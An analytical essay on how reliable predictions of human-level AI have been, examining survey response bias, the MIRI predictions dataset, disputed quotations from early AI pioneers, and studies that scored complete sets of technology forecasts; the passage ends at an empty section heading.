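Surveys avoid some of the selection that affects public statements, but people can still decline to answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in a journal in October 2025, describes the largest survey to test for this. In October 2023 they emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%.

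With so many people missing, the results could be badly skewed if optimists were more willing to take part. Grace and colleagues tried to limit how much people's opinions affected their decision to participate. They paid $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, after payment had substantially raised the response rate in a pilot. They described the topic in their emails only as the future of AI progress, but the emails also included some of the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys, so a curious recipient could have worked out what the questions would be about.

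They then used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents by gender, region, career stage, citations and employer. The largest difference was in employment. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

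These differences matter only if the underrepresented groups would have given different answers. Most of the characteristics were not statistically significantly associated with the dates respondents gave. The exception was region: people who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others did. The survey defined this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues also found that only 7.6% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to when it would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject did not dominate the sample.

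They conclude that there is no sign of strong participation bias. That is reasonable for the traits they could observe, but the comparison would miss a difference in response rates between optimists and pessimists of the same age, region and employer.

The shortage of industry researchers probably has little effect on the overall result. Suppose that 30% of non-respondents worked in industry, compared with about 18% of respondents. Industry researchers would then make up about 28% of everyone invited. Even if they expected high-level machine intelligence 10 years earlier than academics on average, the survey's average date would be about one year too late. The shortage matters more for comparing insiders with their peers, because it leaves fewer of the people who work closest to the technology. Publishing at a conference also does not make someone an insider in the sense that a founder or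 chief scientist is.

The gap in the MIRI dataset could also partly come from wording. In the same survey, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, although the two descriptions seem to mean nearly the same thing. People in the MIRI dataset chose their own words, so if AGI researchers had a less demanding milestone in mind than other AI researchers, their dates would be earlier even if both groups expected the same progress.

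### Selection or knowledge

AGI researchers may also give earlier dates because they know more. Grace suggests that they could be close enough to the work to see human-level AI coming, while others find out later. AI researchers in other subfields would be partly informed, so their dates would fall between those of AGI researchers and the public, as they do in the dataset. AI Impacts concedes that this explanation is hard to rule out. Grace also suggests the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. She still finds it hard to imagine that selection has no effect.

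If the 18-year gap is entirely due to knowledge, a reader should accept the AGI researchers' dates and ignore the others, but if it is entirely due to selection, the wider field's dates are the better guide.

Grace considered whether the spread of the predictions could show which explanation was right. The planning fallacy might shorten every AI researcher's predicted wait by the same proportion, such as half. Selection would make the AGI researchers' dates look like the early part of the AI researchers' range. Knowledge might produce a narrower band of dates, or dates that no outsider had named. She concluded that all three patterns would look similar on a graph and that all roughly fitted the data.

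How people's predicted dates change over time would be more informative than a comparison at one point in time. The explanations for insiders' optimism predict different changes when people join or leave an AI laboratory, and when outsiders see what insiders have seen.

| Observation | Optimists select themselves | Insiders know more | Insiders overrate their own project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates given before joining | Already early | Similar to peers' | Similar to peers' |
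| Change after joining | Little | Earlier | Earlier |
| Change after leaving | Little | Little at first | Later |
| Outsiders who see the insiders' evidence | Little change | Earlier | Little change |
| Short-term forecasts, once due | Too early | More accurate than peers' | Too early, mainly for their own work |

The table is based on the assumption that new evidence inside the laboratory suggests faster progress. If it suggests slower progress, knowledgeable insiders would give later dates than their peers. The last row is the most practical to test, because forecasts for the next year or two can be scored soon. Researchers would need to ask insiders and outsiders the same questions at the same time, including questions about competitors' products. A good record on short-term questions would be strong evidence that insiders know more about current work, though weaker evidence about AGI.

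Grace and colleagues found that how long respondents had worked in their field had no significant effect on when they expected high-level machine intelligence. If working in AI steadily moved people towards earlier dates, whether through knowledge or attachment to their work, veterans would probably give earlier dates than newcomers. But the comparison involved only about 200 people, and pessimists may have left the field over the years, so the result is only weak evidence for selection.

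The other piece of evidence slightly favours the explanation that insiders know more. Survey respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The wider field had moved towards the earlier dates that AGI researchers had been giving for years, as one would expect if insiders' knowledge was spreading. Scored forecasts in which experts underestimated recent AI progress also support this explanation. But systems such as ChatGPT, which appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, may have surprised insiders too. If insiders already knew what was coming, their dates should have moved much less than 13 years over the same period. Checking that would require dates from the same insiders before and after.

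## AI predictions since the 1950s: what was recorded, misquoted and left out

Much of what people say about AI experts' past predictions of when AI would arrive rests on one database. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analysed the 95 and concluded that experts had shown no special skill at predicting its arrival. In a later version of the collection, known as the MIRI dataset, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

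### How statements became dates

Many of the 95 predictions did not name a single year for human-level AI. Some gave a range or a probability, and others concerned AI somewhat below or far above human level. Armstrong reduced each to one "median" date. He used the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. If a source reported the opinions of many experts, he used the middle one, so a survey of dozens of people became a single prediction. If someone gave a date only for weaker or stronger AI, he left the date unchanged, because the list contained about as many predictions of weaker AI as of stronger AI.

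The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts, excluding dates beyond 2100. The most common predicted wait was 16 to 25 years, given in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). A cynical explanation is that a date about 20 years away makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong during their current career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the cluster only weak evidence that experts prefer such dates.

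Part of the cluster could come from how Armstrong read the statements. "Within forty years" means 20 years if it is read as the midpoint of a range that starts now, and 40 if it is read as an end date. He judged such phrases case by case. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that people who expect AI "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably don't disagree by 50 years, but taking midpoints could make it seem that they do. People who are guessing may also choose 20 because it is a round number.

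AI Impacts cleaned the data by removing duplicates, survey results, entries that were not about general AI, and repeated predictions that one person made within ten years. It also added some missing predictions, which brought the total to 65. It read the statements differently too, recording up to two dates for each: the earliest year by which the statement implies that AI will probably exist, and the latest year at which it implies that AI probably won't. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second date. This version can therefore include reverse predictions such as Kapor's side of the Turing test bet.

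| Version of the data | Median date |
|---|---|
| Original 95, Armstrong's reading | 2030 |
| Cleaned 65, Armstrong's reading | 2030 |
| Cleaned 65, latest year AI probably won't exist | 2033 |
| Cleaned 65, earliest year AI probably will exist | 2037 |

Removing nearly a third of the entries did not change the median, but interpreting the same statements differently moved it by three to seven years.

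Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate when the predictor would die for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) were within five years of the expected death, so they rejected the law. If the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it, about 17% would fall in that window by chance, so 22% is not much higher. The law also implies that older people should predict shorter waits, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted wait (−0.017). These data don't suggest that predictors choose dates to fit their lifespans, though they may be wishful in other ways.

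### Do current predictions resemble the failed ones?

Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala plotted the number of years between when each failed prediction was made and the date it gave, and saw an "uncanny similarity" to the graphs for experts and non-experts as a whole. They inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

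AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference, because only predictions with early dates could have failed by then. To see how this affects the comparison, suppose a different 30 people made predictions in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000. Each time, ten said AI was 10 years away, ten said 20 and ten said 30. No AI had arrived by the end of 2010.

| Predicted wait | All predictions | Failed by the end of 2010 |
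|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 | 30 |
| 20 years | 30 | 20 |
| 30 years | 30 | 10 |

Predictions of a 10-year wait make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions, even though forecasters' habits never changed. For the failures to have the same proportions as the full set, a new group of forecasters in 2010 would have to predict very differently, for example by making 60 predictions of 10 years, 30 of 20 years and none of 30. A close match between failed predictions and all predictions would therefore suggest that recent forecasters differ from earlier ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala concluded. The problem would be minor if the predictions were much further apart in time than the waits they describe, but AI Impacts puts both at around 20 years in this dataset.

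Fifteen failures are too few to show much about the shape of a distribution. It is better to compare old predictions with new ones, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts did this for predictions made before and after 2000 and found that both groups expected similar waits for AI. The share of people who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But all six predictions from before 1980 gave a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen less than 2% of the time if early and late predictors thought alike.

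Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion therefore has some support, although their argument for it was faulty. If people have predicted similar waits for decades, they may not be using what they learn as time passes. But AI Impacts notes that some reasonable forecasters would also do this. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already, will give it an even chance of arriving within 20 years, whether asked in 1980 or in 2000. Such a forecaster is consistent, but would have to think that two decades of research had given no evidence of how close AI was.

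### Public statements and surveys

A prediction entered the database only if it was published and someone then collected it. Early dates are more likely to pass both steps, because near events seem more urgent, optimists are more likely to enter the field, and collectors overlook reverse predictions, as they did with the Kurzweil–Kapor bet and the "70 years" entries. AI Impacts adds that people tend to state beliefs they think others don't share, which is why "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work". This tendency favours very late dates as well as very early ones.

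Surveys should suffer less from these problems. Answering takes little effort and is usually anonymous, so people with no message to promote also take part. The gap between survey answers and public statements is therefore a rough measure of publication bias. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with statements by similar kinds of people.

| Survey | Median date in survey | Median date in similar people's statements | Difference |
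|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | 11 years later |
| Kruel, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09 | 2040 | 2033 | 7 years later |
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 | 23 years later |
| FHI | 2050 | 2033–2062 | Within range |
| Klein | 2050 | 2030–2062 | Within range |
| AI@50 | 2056 | 2051–2062 | Within range |

AI Impacts used comparisons like these to estimate that the dates predicted in public statements are less than a decade earlier than those in surveys. The estimate is rough partly because three of the surveys mixed different kinds of people, so they could only be compared with a range, and because Alexander Kruel's interviews appear in both the statements and the surveys. The true gap may also be wider. Surveys often record the year when a person thinks AI becomes more likely than not, while a public statement may only mention a later year that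 the person happened to be discussing, which makes the person look less optimistic than they were.

A bias of up to a decade can shift the median prediction, but it is too small to explain the fifty-year gaps between individual experts' predictions.

### Where the predictions came from

Muehlhauser (2016) checked the collection for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder that was trying to judge how soon advanced AI might arrive. He traced many published predictions to their original sources and sorted the 65 in the cleaned dataset by who had made them. Three groups account for 46 of them, or 71%. Five predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Kruel, a transhumanist, conducted in 2011 and 2012. (His page gives 29 for everyone else, but that would make 75 predictions in all. The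 correct figure must be 19 if the other counts are right.)

The collectors had links to two of these groups. They worked with MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the circle of futurists. MIRI also created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that most of the predictions were simply easy for the collectors to find, and that people who knew the machine learning community might have found quite different ones. He came across several others. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that AI Impacts knew of around 1,300 public predictions of human-level AI by 2018, although they varied in quality and some may date from after 2012.

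The search also found only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men made their predictions by extrapolating the growth of computing power until it matched an estimate for the human brain. So for the 1970s and 1980s, at least, the collection offers very little support for the common claim that AI researchers have always said AI was 20 years away.

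### The Simon and Minsky quotations

Most people know the early predictions from a few quotations. In 1960, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, an online list of failed forecasts, includes a version of the sentence dated 1965, without the surrounding passage.

That passage is about how people and machines would divide work. Simon expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in jobs such as manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and some services. He thought people would be only "somewhat less involved" in an organisation's daily work. Muehlhauser therefore finds it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI.

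In context, Simon's prediction holds up better on employment than on technology. His famous sentence is about what machines would be able to do, which he distinguished from what it would pay to have them do. People can keep a comparative advantage even when machines are better at everything, as long as the machines' lead is smaller in some jobs than in others. The technological claim failed, because machines in 1980 were nowhere near able to do every kind of work a person could. A scorecard should still record that Simon expected only modest changes in who did the work.

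Simon's chess forecast is easier to judge. He said in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

The quotation from Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, may not be genuine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for Life magazine, Darrach (1970) quotes Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. When Minsky saw the article, he vehemently denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. He later told an interviewer that the quotation was "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the scientists who built the robot, complained that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context.

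Muehlhauser found other reasons to distrust the article. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth, though according to one historian it could barely get down a straight corridor. Even so, Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021) repeats the prediction in a timeline of failures, and Armstrong and Sotala cite Darrach's article as an example of people claiming that AI was imminent.

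Minsky could still have said something like it. The journalist John Horgan, who interviewed him in 1993, recalls in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me “Racist”* (Horgan, 2026) that a former associate warned him about Minsky's "penchant for outrageous utterances". The associate advised Horgan not to use such a remark unless Minsky said it three times. Minsky later claimed to have shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who joked that AI would take between four and 400 years. McCarthy was giving a range of five to 500 years by 1972, but the earliest evidence Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981.

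The denial doesn't make Minsky a cautious forecaster. In his own 1967 book, he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A scorecard can use that prediction instead of the disputed one. Its deadline is vaguer, but if a generation is about 30 years, it had passed by the end of the century. Minsky would still have a failed prediction on his record, but for a forecast of decades instead of three to eight years.

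Darrach also reported less extreme views, which later lists leave out. Many of the other researchers he asked thought Minsky's timetable was too short, and a common reply was "give us 15 years". Some computer experts seriously doubted that machines would ever match the finer processes of the human mind. If the article is unreliable about Minsky, it may be unreliable about these researchers and experts too.

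### What other researchers expected

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the results of a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. Of these, 63 estimated how long it would take to build a computer with adult human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the article gives few details of how the survey was done, and it is unclear whether Donald Michie ran it himself.

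| Expected wait | Respondents | Result by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | – |
| 10 years | 1 | Too early |
| 20 years | 16 | Too early |
| 50 years | 20 | Too early |
| More than 50 years | 26 | Correct |

The last column assumes that human-level AI had not arrived by the end of 2022, fifty years after the survey. The 26 people who expected it to take more than 50 years make up 41% of those who answered. Muehlhauser gives 42%, using the version of the results in Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society*. Only 27% chose 20 years or less. The 20 people who chose 50 years are harder to score, because there was no option between 20 and 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, suggests that some of them may have rounded up from 35 years.

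The survey's 63 respondents gave a median answer of 50 years, which Grace pointed out in 2015 was longer than in almost all the surveys since, but all six pre-1980 statements in the cleaned MIRI dataset gave waits of less than 30 years. Armstrong's rules turned a whole survey into one prediction, so the 63 respondents had far less influence on the database than 63 separate predictions would have had. The original dataset contained only eleven other predictions from before 1980, plus an entry that Grace found was probably the same survey, entered again from another publication.

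Sotala compared the survey with the rest of the database in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post that Armstrong published for him. The experts who had chosen to publish predictions were clearly more optimistic than those surveyed. He treats this as one data point for the idea that mainstream experts are more pessimistic than the ones we keep hearing about.

The 1972 survey is limited evidence of what researchers expected in the field's first years. By then, they had seen 16 years of slow progress since the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. The respondents might have given much earlier dates in 1960, but nobody is known to have surveyed them then.

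For the earlier period, historians have to rely on what researchers published, and Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI papers did not discuss how soon human-level AI would arrive. He thinks most early AI scientists may have been more sceptical than Simon and Minsky but had less reason to write about it. However, the lack of forecasts is weak evidence of scepticism, because an optimist writing a technical paper would also have had little reason to include one.

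Some doubters spoke up at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and an organiser of the Dartmouth conference, argued at a 1961 panel that pattern recognition and translation might need a type of computer that did not yet exist. At the same panel, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computing was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. In 1963, Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

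Shannon and Pierce gave no year, so these remarks could not be entered in a database of dated predictions. AI Impacts' second column can include a prediction such as "not by 1980", but not one such as "a long way off". Sceptics who said the date was unknowable are missing for the same reason.

### Over-optimism that remains after checking

Muehlhauser finds that the early hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, though he thinks people often exaggerate it. Some of the genuine predictions were very bold. In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978. By 1970 he had moved a similar forecast to 1994, give or take ten years. McCarthy is said to have founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. He later admitted that AI was harder than he and his colleagues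 had thought.

The optimism faded, and after about 1973 few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Muehlhauser concludes that another boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on a narrow task. During that boom, senior researchers warned their colleagues not to repeat the earlier exaggerations and coined the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared. The record therefore fits a burst of over-optimism among some founders better than it fits sixty years of repeated over-optimism.

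Muehlhauser also asked himself what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have shared the optimism if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He admits he can't be sure, since he already knew how the next fifty years went.

The same difficulty affects the study by Armstrong and colleagues, which examined five famous AI predictions in detail and drew the general lesson that experts are overconfident. In one of the five, the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, who were leading experts with a sensible research plan, greatly underestimated the problem. In another, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, correctly argued in 1965 that the methods of the time would run into trouble, although he went too far in suggesting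 that computers were close to their limits.

People remember experts who were spectacularly wrong and outsiders who turned out to be right, so a sample of famous predictions will make experts look worse, and outsiders better, than they were. Experts who made cautious claims in the 1960s would probably not be famous, and neither would a philosopher whose criticisms were mistaken. This bias is weaker for the Dartmouth workshop, which would be famous for launching the field even if its plan had succeeded.

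Overconfidence also shows up in polls, where fame plays no part in who gets counted, but the polls on human-level AI offer limited evidence of it. Respondents to the 1972 survey weren't asked how confident they were. Of the 63, 37 gave dates that were too early, but someone who thought 1992 only slightly more likely than not wasn't necessarily overconfident. Sotala's comparison left out polls taken at AGI conferences because attendees are "extremely self-selected".

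Taking every prediction from one source is a way to avoid selection by fame. Armstrong and colleagues did this with the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which they split into 172 statements. Nine volunteers made 531 assessments of the statements, taken in random order, and counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. They chose true or weakly true in 42% of the assessments and false or weakly false in 46%, and couldn't classify the rest. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned rated 102 of 108 predictions correct, or 127 of 147.

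Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive because many of the predictions were specific and some failed for that reason. But they acknowledged that hindsight makes it hard to judge how surprising a prediction would have been in 1999.

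## Studies that scored every forecast in a set

The volunteers who assessed Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 could calculate a hit rate because they judged a complete set rather than a list of famous errors. Researchers have scored several other sets of technology forecasts and found success rates from 14% to 76%. The rates differ at least partly because the teams defined success differently and excluded different forecasts as too vague to judge.

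### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned professional futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and counted it as accurate if its average rating fell in the top two grades. The experts gave some of their highest ratings to the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and some of their lowest to human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

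*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. Albright dropped none of the 100 forecasts for vagueness, so the panel had to rate entries such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The panelists disagreed most about the ambiguous ones.

Whether 45% is a poor result depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on the list, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser interprets this using the next list in the book, 25 "less likely" innovations on which the two men would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so they must have given each of the 100 likelier innovations a higher probability. On this reading, they expected at least 83 successes and got about 45,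 which is severe overconfidence. However, they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

The panel asked only whether each innovation had arrived by 2000. An innovation that appeared in 1970 scored the same as one that appeared in 1999, so the exercise could identify forecasts that were too optimistic but not those that were too cautious.

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. Albright suggests that long-range forecasts were easier in computing because its falling costs and rising capabilities were already visible in 1967.

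### Whether a technology arrives and when

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts on their timing. Their work came out of a project for the US Defense Department that covered 300 technology forecasts. A forecast succeeded if the event happened no further from the predicted date than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. An event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003, so a technology that arrived in 1995 counted as a miss.

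Fye and colleagues found that about 38% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, while quantitative methods predicted dates more accurately.

Carie Mullins, one of the co-authors, later led a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Open Philanthropy paid for the study and chose its source documents, 17 reports by governments, international bodies and think tanks. One report had no forecasts of its own. Mullins' team extracted 769 forecasts from the other 16 and dropped eight, mostly for vague wording. They did not determine the outcomes of another 326, because they ran out of time or found too little information. Of the remaining 435 forecasts, 152 (35%) succeeded.

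The success rate would be 20% if all 326 unverified forecasts had failed and 63% if they had all succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but a technology that never appeared may leave less evidence than one that did, in which case the true rate is below 35%.

Mullins concludes, as Fye and colleagues did for their set, that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. But she could measure the error in years only for events that had happened, which left 236 of 423 forecasts after she removed 12 outliers. Her calculation therefore excludes the most over-optimistic forecasts, whose events still hadn't occurred.

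This matters most for the forecasts based on expert opinion. In 19 cases the event had occurred, on average six years earlier than predicted, which makes the experts look cautious. Another 39 expert forecasts had no date of occurrence. The errors in the two groups would cancel out if those 39 events came just over three years late on average, but anything predicted for 2000 that hadn't happened by 2018 was already 18 years late. Including them would probably make the experts look optimistic, although a few may have been forecasts that some condition would persist, which have no arrival date. The dataset also contained no predictions that something would not happen, so no forecaster could get credit for being doubtful.

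Only 10 of the 61 expert forecasts succeeded (16%), compared with 48% of those based on quantitative trends. Mullins estimated that random guessing would succeed 21% of the time, assuming that an event was equally likely to fall in any of 59 years and that the average forecast allowed a window of about 12 years. The lack of a statistically significant shortfall among the experts does not justify her conclusion that every method beat guessing. Their shortfall is significant (p = 0.04) in an appendix table that keeps the outliers and credits the experts with nine successes. However, nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one 1964 study by the RAND Corporation, so they are weak evidence about experts in general.

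### Military technology in 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest success rate. Kott and Perconti, the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020. They kept five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army project, and an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. They took 81 statements from these sources and left out claims they considered too vague, such as "growing role of information", but didn't report how many they left out.

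Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and the average score was 0.76. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, a system of the kind described had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any technologically developed country. A weapon that existed in 2005 therefore scored as well as one that appeared in 2019, even if no army had adopted either.

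| Study | Forecasts scored | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Arrived by 2000, in the panel's view | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | From a project covering 300 | Arrived within 30% of the predicted wait | 38–39% up to 10 years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Same, or within the range the forecaster gave | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | A working system existed somewhere by 2020 | Average score of 0.76 |

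Kott and Perconti contrast their result with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long-range forecasts, but the two figures measure different things. If Fye and colleagues had asked only whether each technology existed by the predicted date, every early arrival would have counted as a success.

Some of Kott and Perconti's other choices made the test harder for the forecasters. They deleted caveats, so a statement that a weapon might be possible if research went well became a prediction that it would exist. They also published two years before the deadline, when some of the predictions they counted as misses could still have come true. Their set also includes predictions that something would not happen. O'Hanlon expected laser weapons not to be available on ground or air platforms, while the novelist and the magazine writer expected airborne lasers that could destroy aircraft.

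The authors acknowledge a more serious gap in that they didn't count technologies that arrived but that none of the five sources had forecast. People who make only safe predictions can score well on them while missing most of what matters.

Forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright found a similar pattern, and Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers were more accurate than most. An AI executive's forecasts about software and about curing diseases may therefore belong in different reference classes.

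### What the scores leave out

Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins' study, had hoped to learn how much to trust forecasts ten or more years ahead. He reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he learned little of value from the past forecasting exercises he examined.

Vague wording was one obstacle to scoring forecasts. A 1964 forecast said that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A judge would have to decide how many services are "many", and whether a program that excels at chess but can do nothing else has a high IQ. Other forecasts from 1964 were so loosely worded that the events seemed to have happened already. One said that the military would have a lightweight, rocket-type weapon for soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka dates from 1942. For five of Mullins' 12 outliers, the date of occurrence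 is earlier than the forecast, probably because the checkers misunderstood what the forecasters meant.

A precise forecast can also be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but Mullins' team found two sources with different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

The forecasters rarely stated how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but overconfident if they claimed 90%. A hit rate also depends on how difficult the questions were. Anyone can achieve a high one by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years. To allow for difficulty, an analyst needs to know how a simple method, such as extending the existing trend or polling educated people at the time, would have done on the same questions. Such comparisons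 seldom exist, and Muehlhauser found the random-guess baselines in Mullins' and Fye's studies unconvincing.

He also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to try hard, because as far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent exercises ever went back to check the results. Executives who publicly predict a date have a different incentive problem, because the prediction may attract investors and recruits years before anyone can score it.

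### Founders' promised delivery dates

Unlike nearly all the other forecasters in these studies, founders who raise money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website, promise to build the product they describe and tell their backers when to expect it. In *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding*, Ethan Mollick (2014) checked what happened to 381 funded design and technology projects. Only 14 had failed outright, but more than 75% of founders delivered later than promised. Larger projects, and those that raised far more than their target, tended to be later.

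Most of the delivery dates that founders gave for their own products in Mollick's study were too early. Mollick counted failures as well as successes, so neither the loss of failed companies nor critics' focus on broken promises can explain this result. It fits the planning fallacy, though founders may also have chosen early dates to attract backers. Some selection remains, because the set excludes projects that never reached their funding target. If backers prefer early delivery dates, over-optimistic dates will be more common among funded projects than among all projects that sought funding.

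The products in Mollick's study were mostly small, and delays typically lasted months. Underestimating how long a factory will take to make a watch is a different mistake from misjudging when an unsolved scientific problem will be solved. The study is therefore good evidence about the dates AI executives give for their next product, but weaker evidence about their dates for AGI.

### Fame and accuracy

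Scoring a complete set of forecasts can also show whether well-known forecasters are better than the rest. In *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (2005) studied 284 experts' forecasts about politics and economics. He gave the experts fixed answers to choose from, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same, so he could score every forecast and compare it with random choice. The experts most in demand with the media were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues.

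Tetlock kept the answers and scores anonymous, so the prominent experts' overconfidence wasn't simply a performance for an audience. Journalists may prefer people who tell a bold, simple story, or years of attention may make people surer of themselves. Either way, someone who starts from well-known predictions will tend to find overconfident people. However, Tetlock's experts were commentators on world affairs, while AI executives are often famous for building something that works, which is at least some evidence of technical understanding.

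Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that someone who correctly predicted an extreme event may well be a worse forecaster than someone who didn't. As an invented example, suppose that five of 100 new products become big hits. A bold forecaster predicts 30 hits, including four of the five, while a cautious one predicts none. The bold forecaster has made 27 errors (26 false alarms and one missed hit) and the cautious one only five, but a magazine editor looking for someone who foresaw a hit will find only the bold forecaster.

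In Denrell and Fang's model, bold forecasters put too much weight on noisy information. They make more extreme predictions, so they get more of the extreme events right but are less accurate overall. Denrell and Fang found results consistent with this in two laboratory experiments and in the Wall Street Journal's surveys of economic forecasters.

The bold forecaster may still be more useful to an investor who loses far more by missing a hit than by backing a dud. In the example, that investor would prefer the bold forecaster if a missed hit cost more than 6.5 times as much as a false alarm. The argument also doesn't apply to someone whose extreme predictions rest on better information, but we need the rest of their predictions to tell them from a reckless forecaster. An executive's early bet on large neural networks doesn't by itself show that the next date the executive predicts is reliable.

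### Recent forecasts of AI progress

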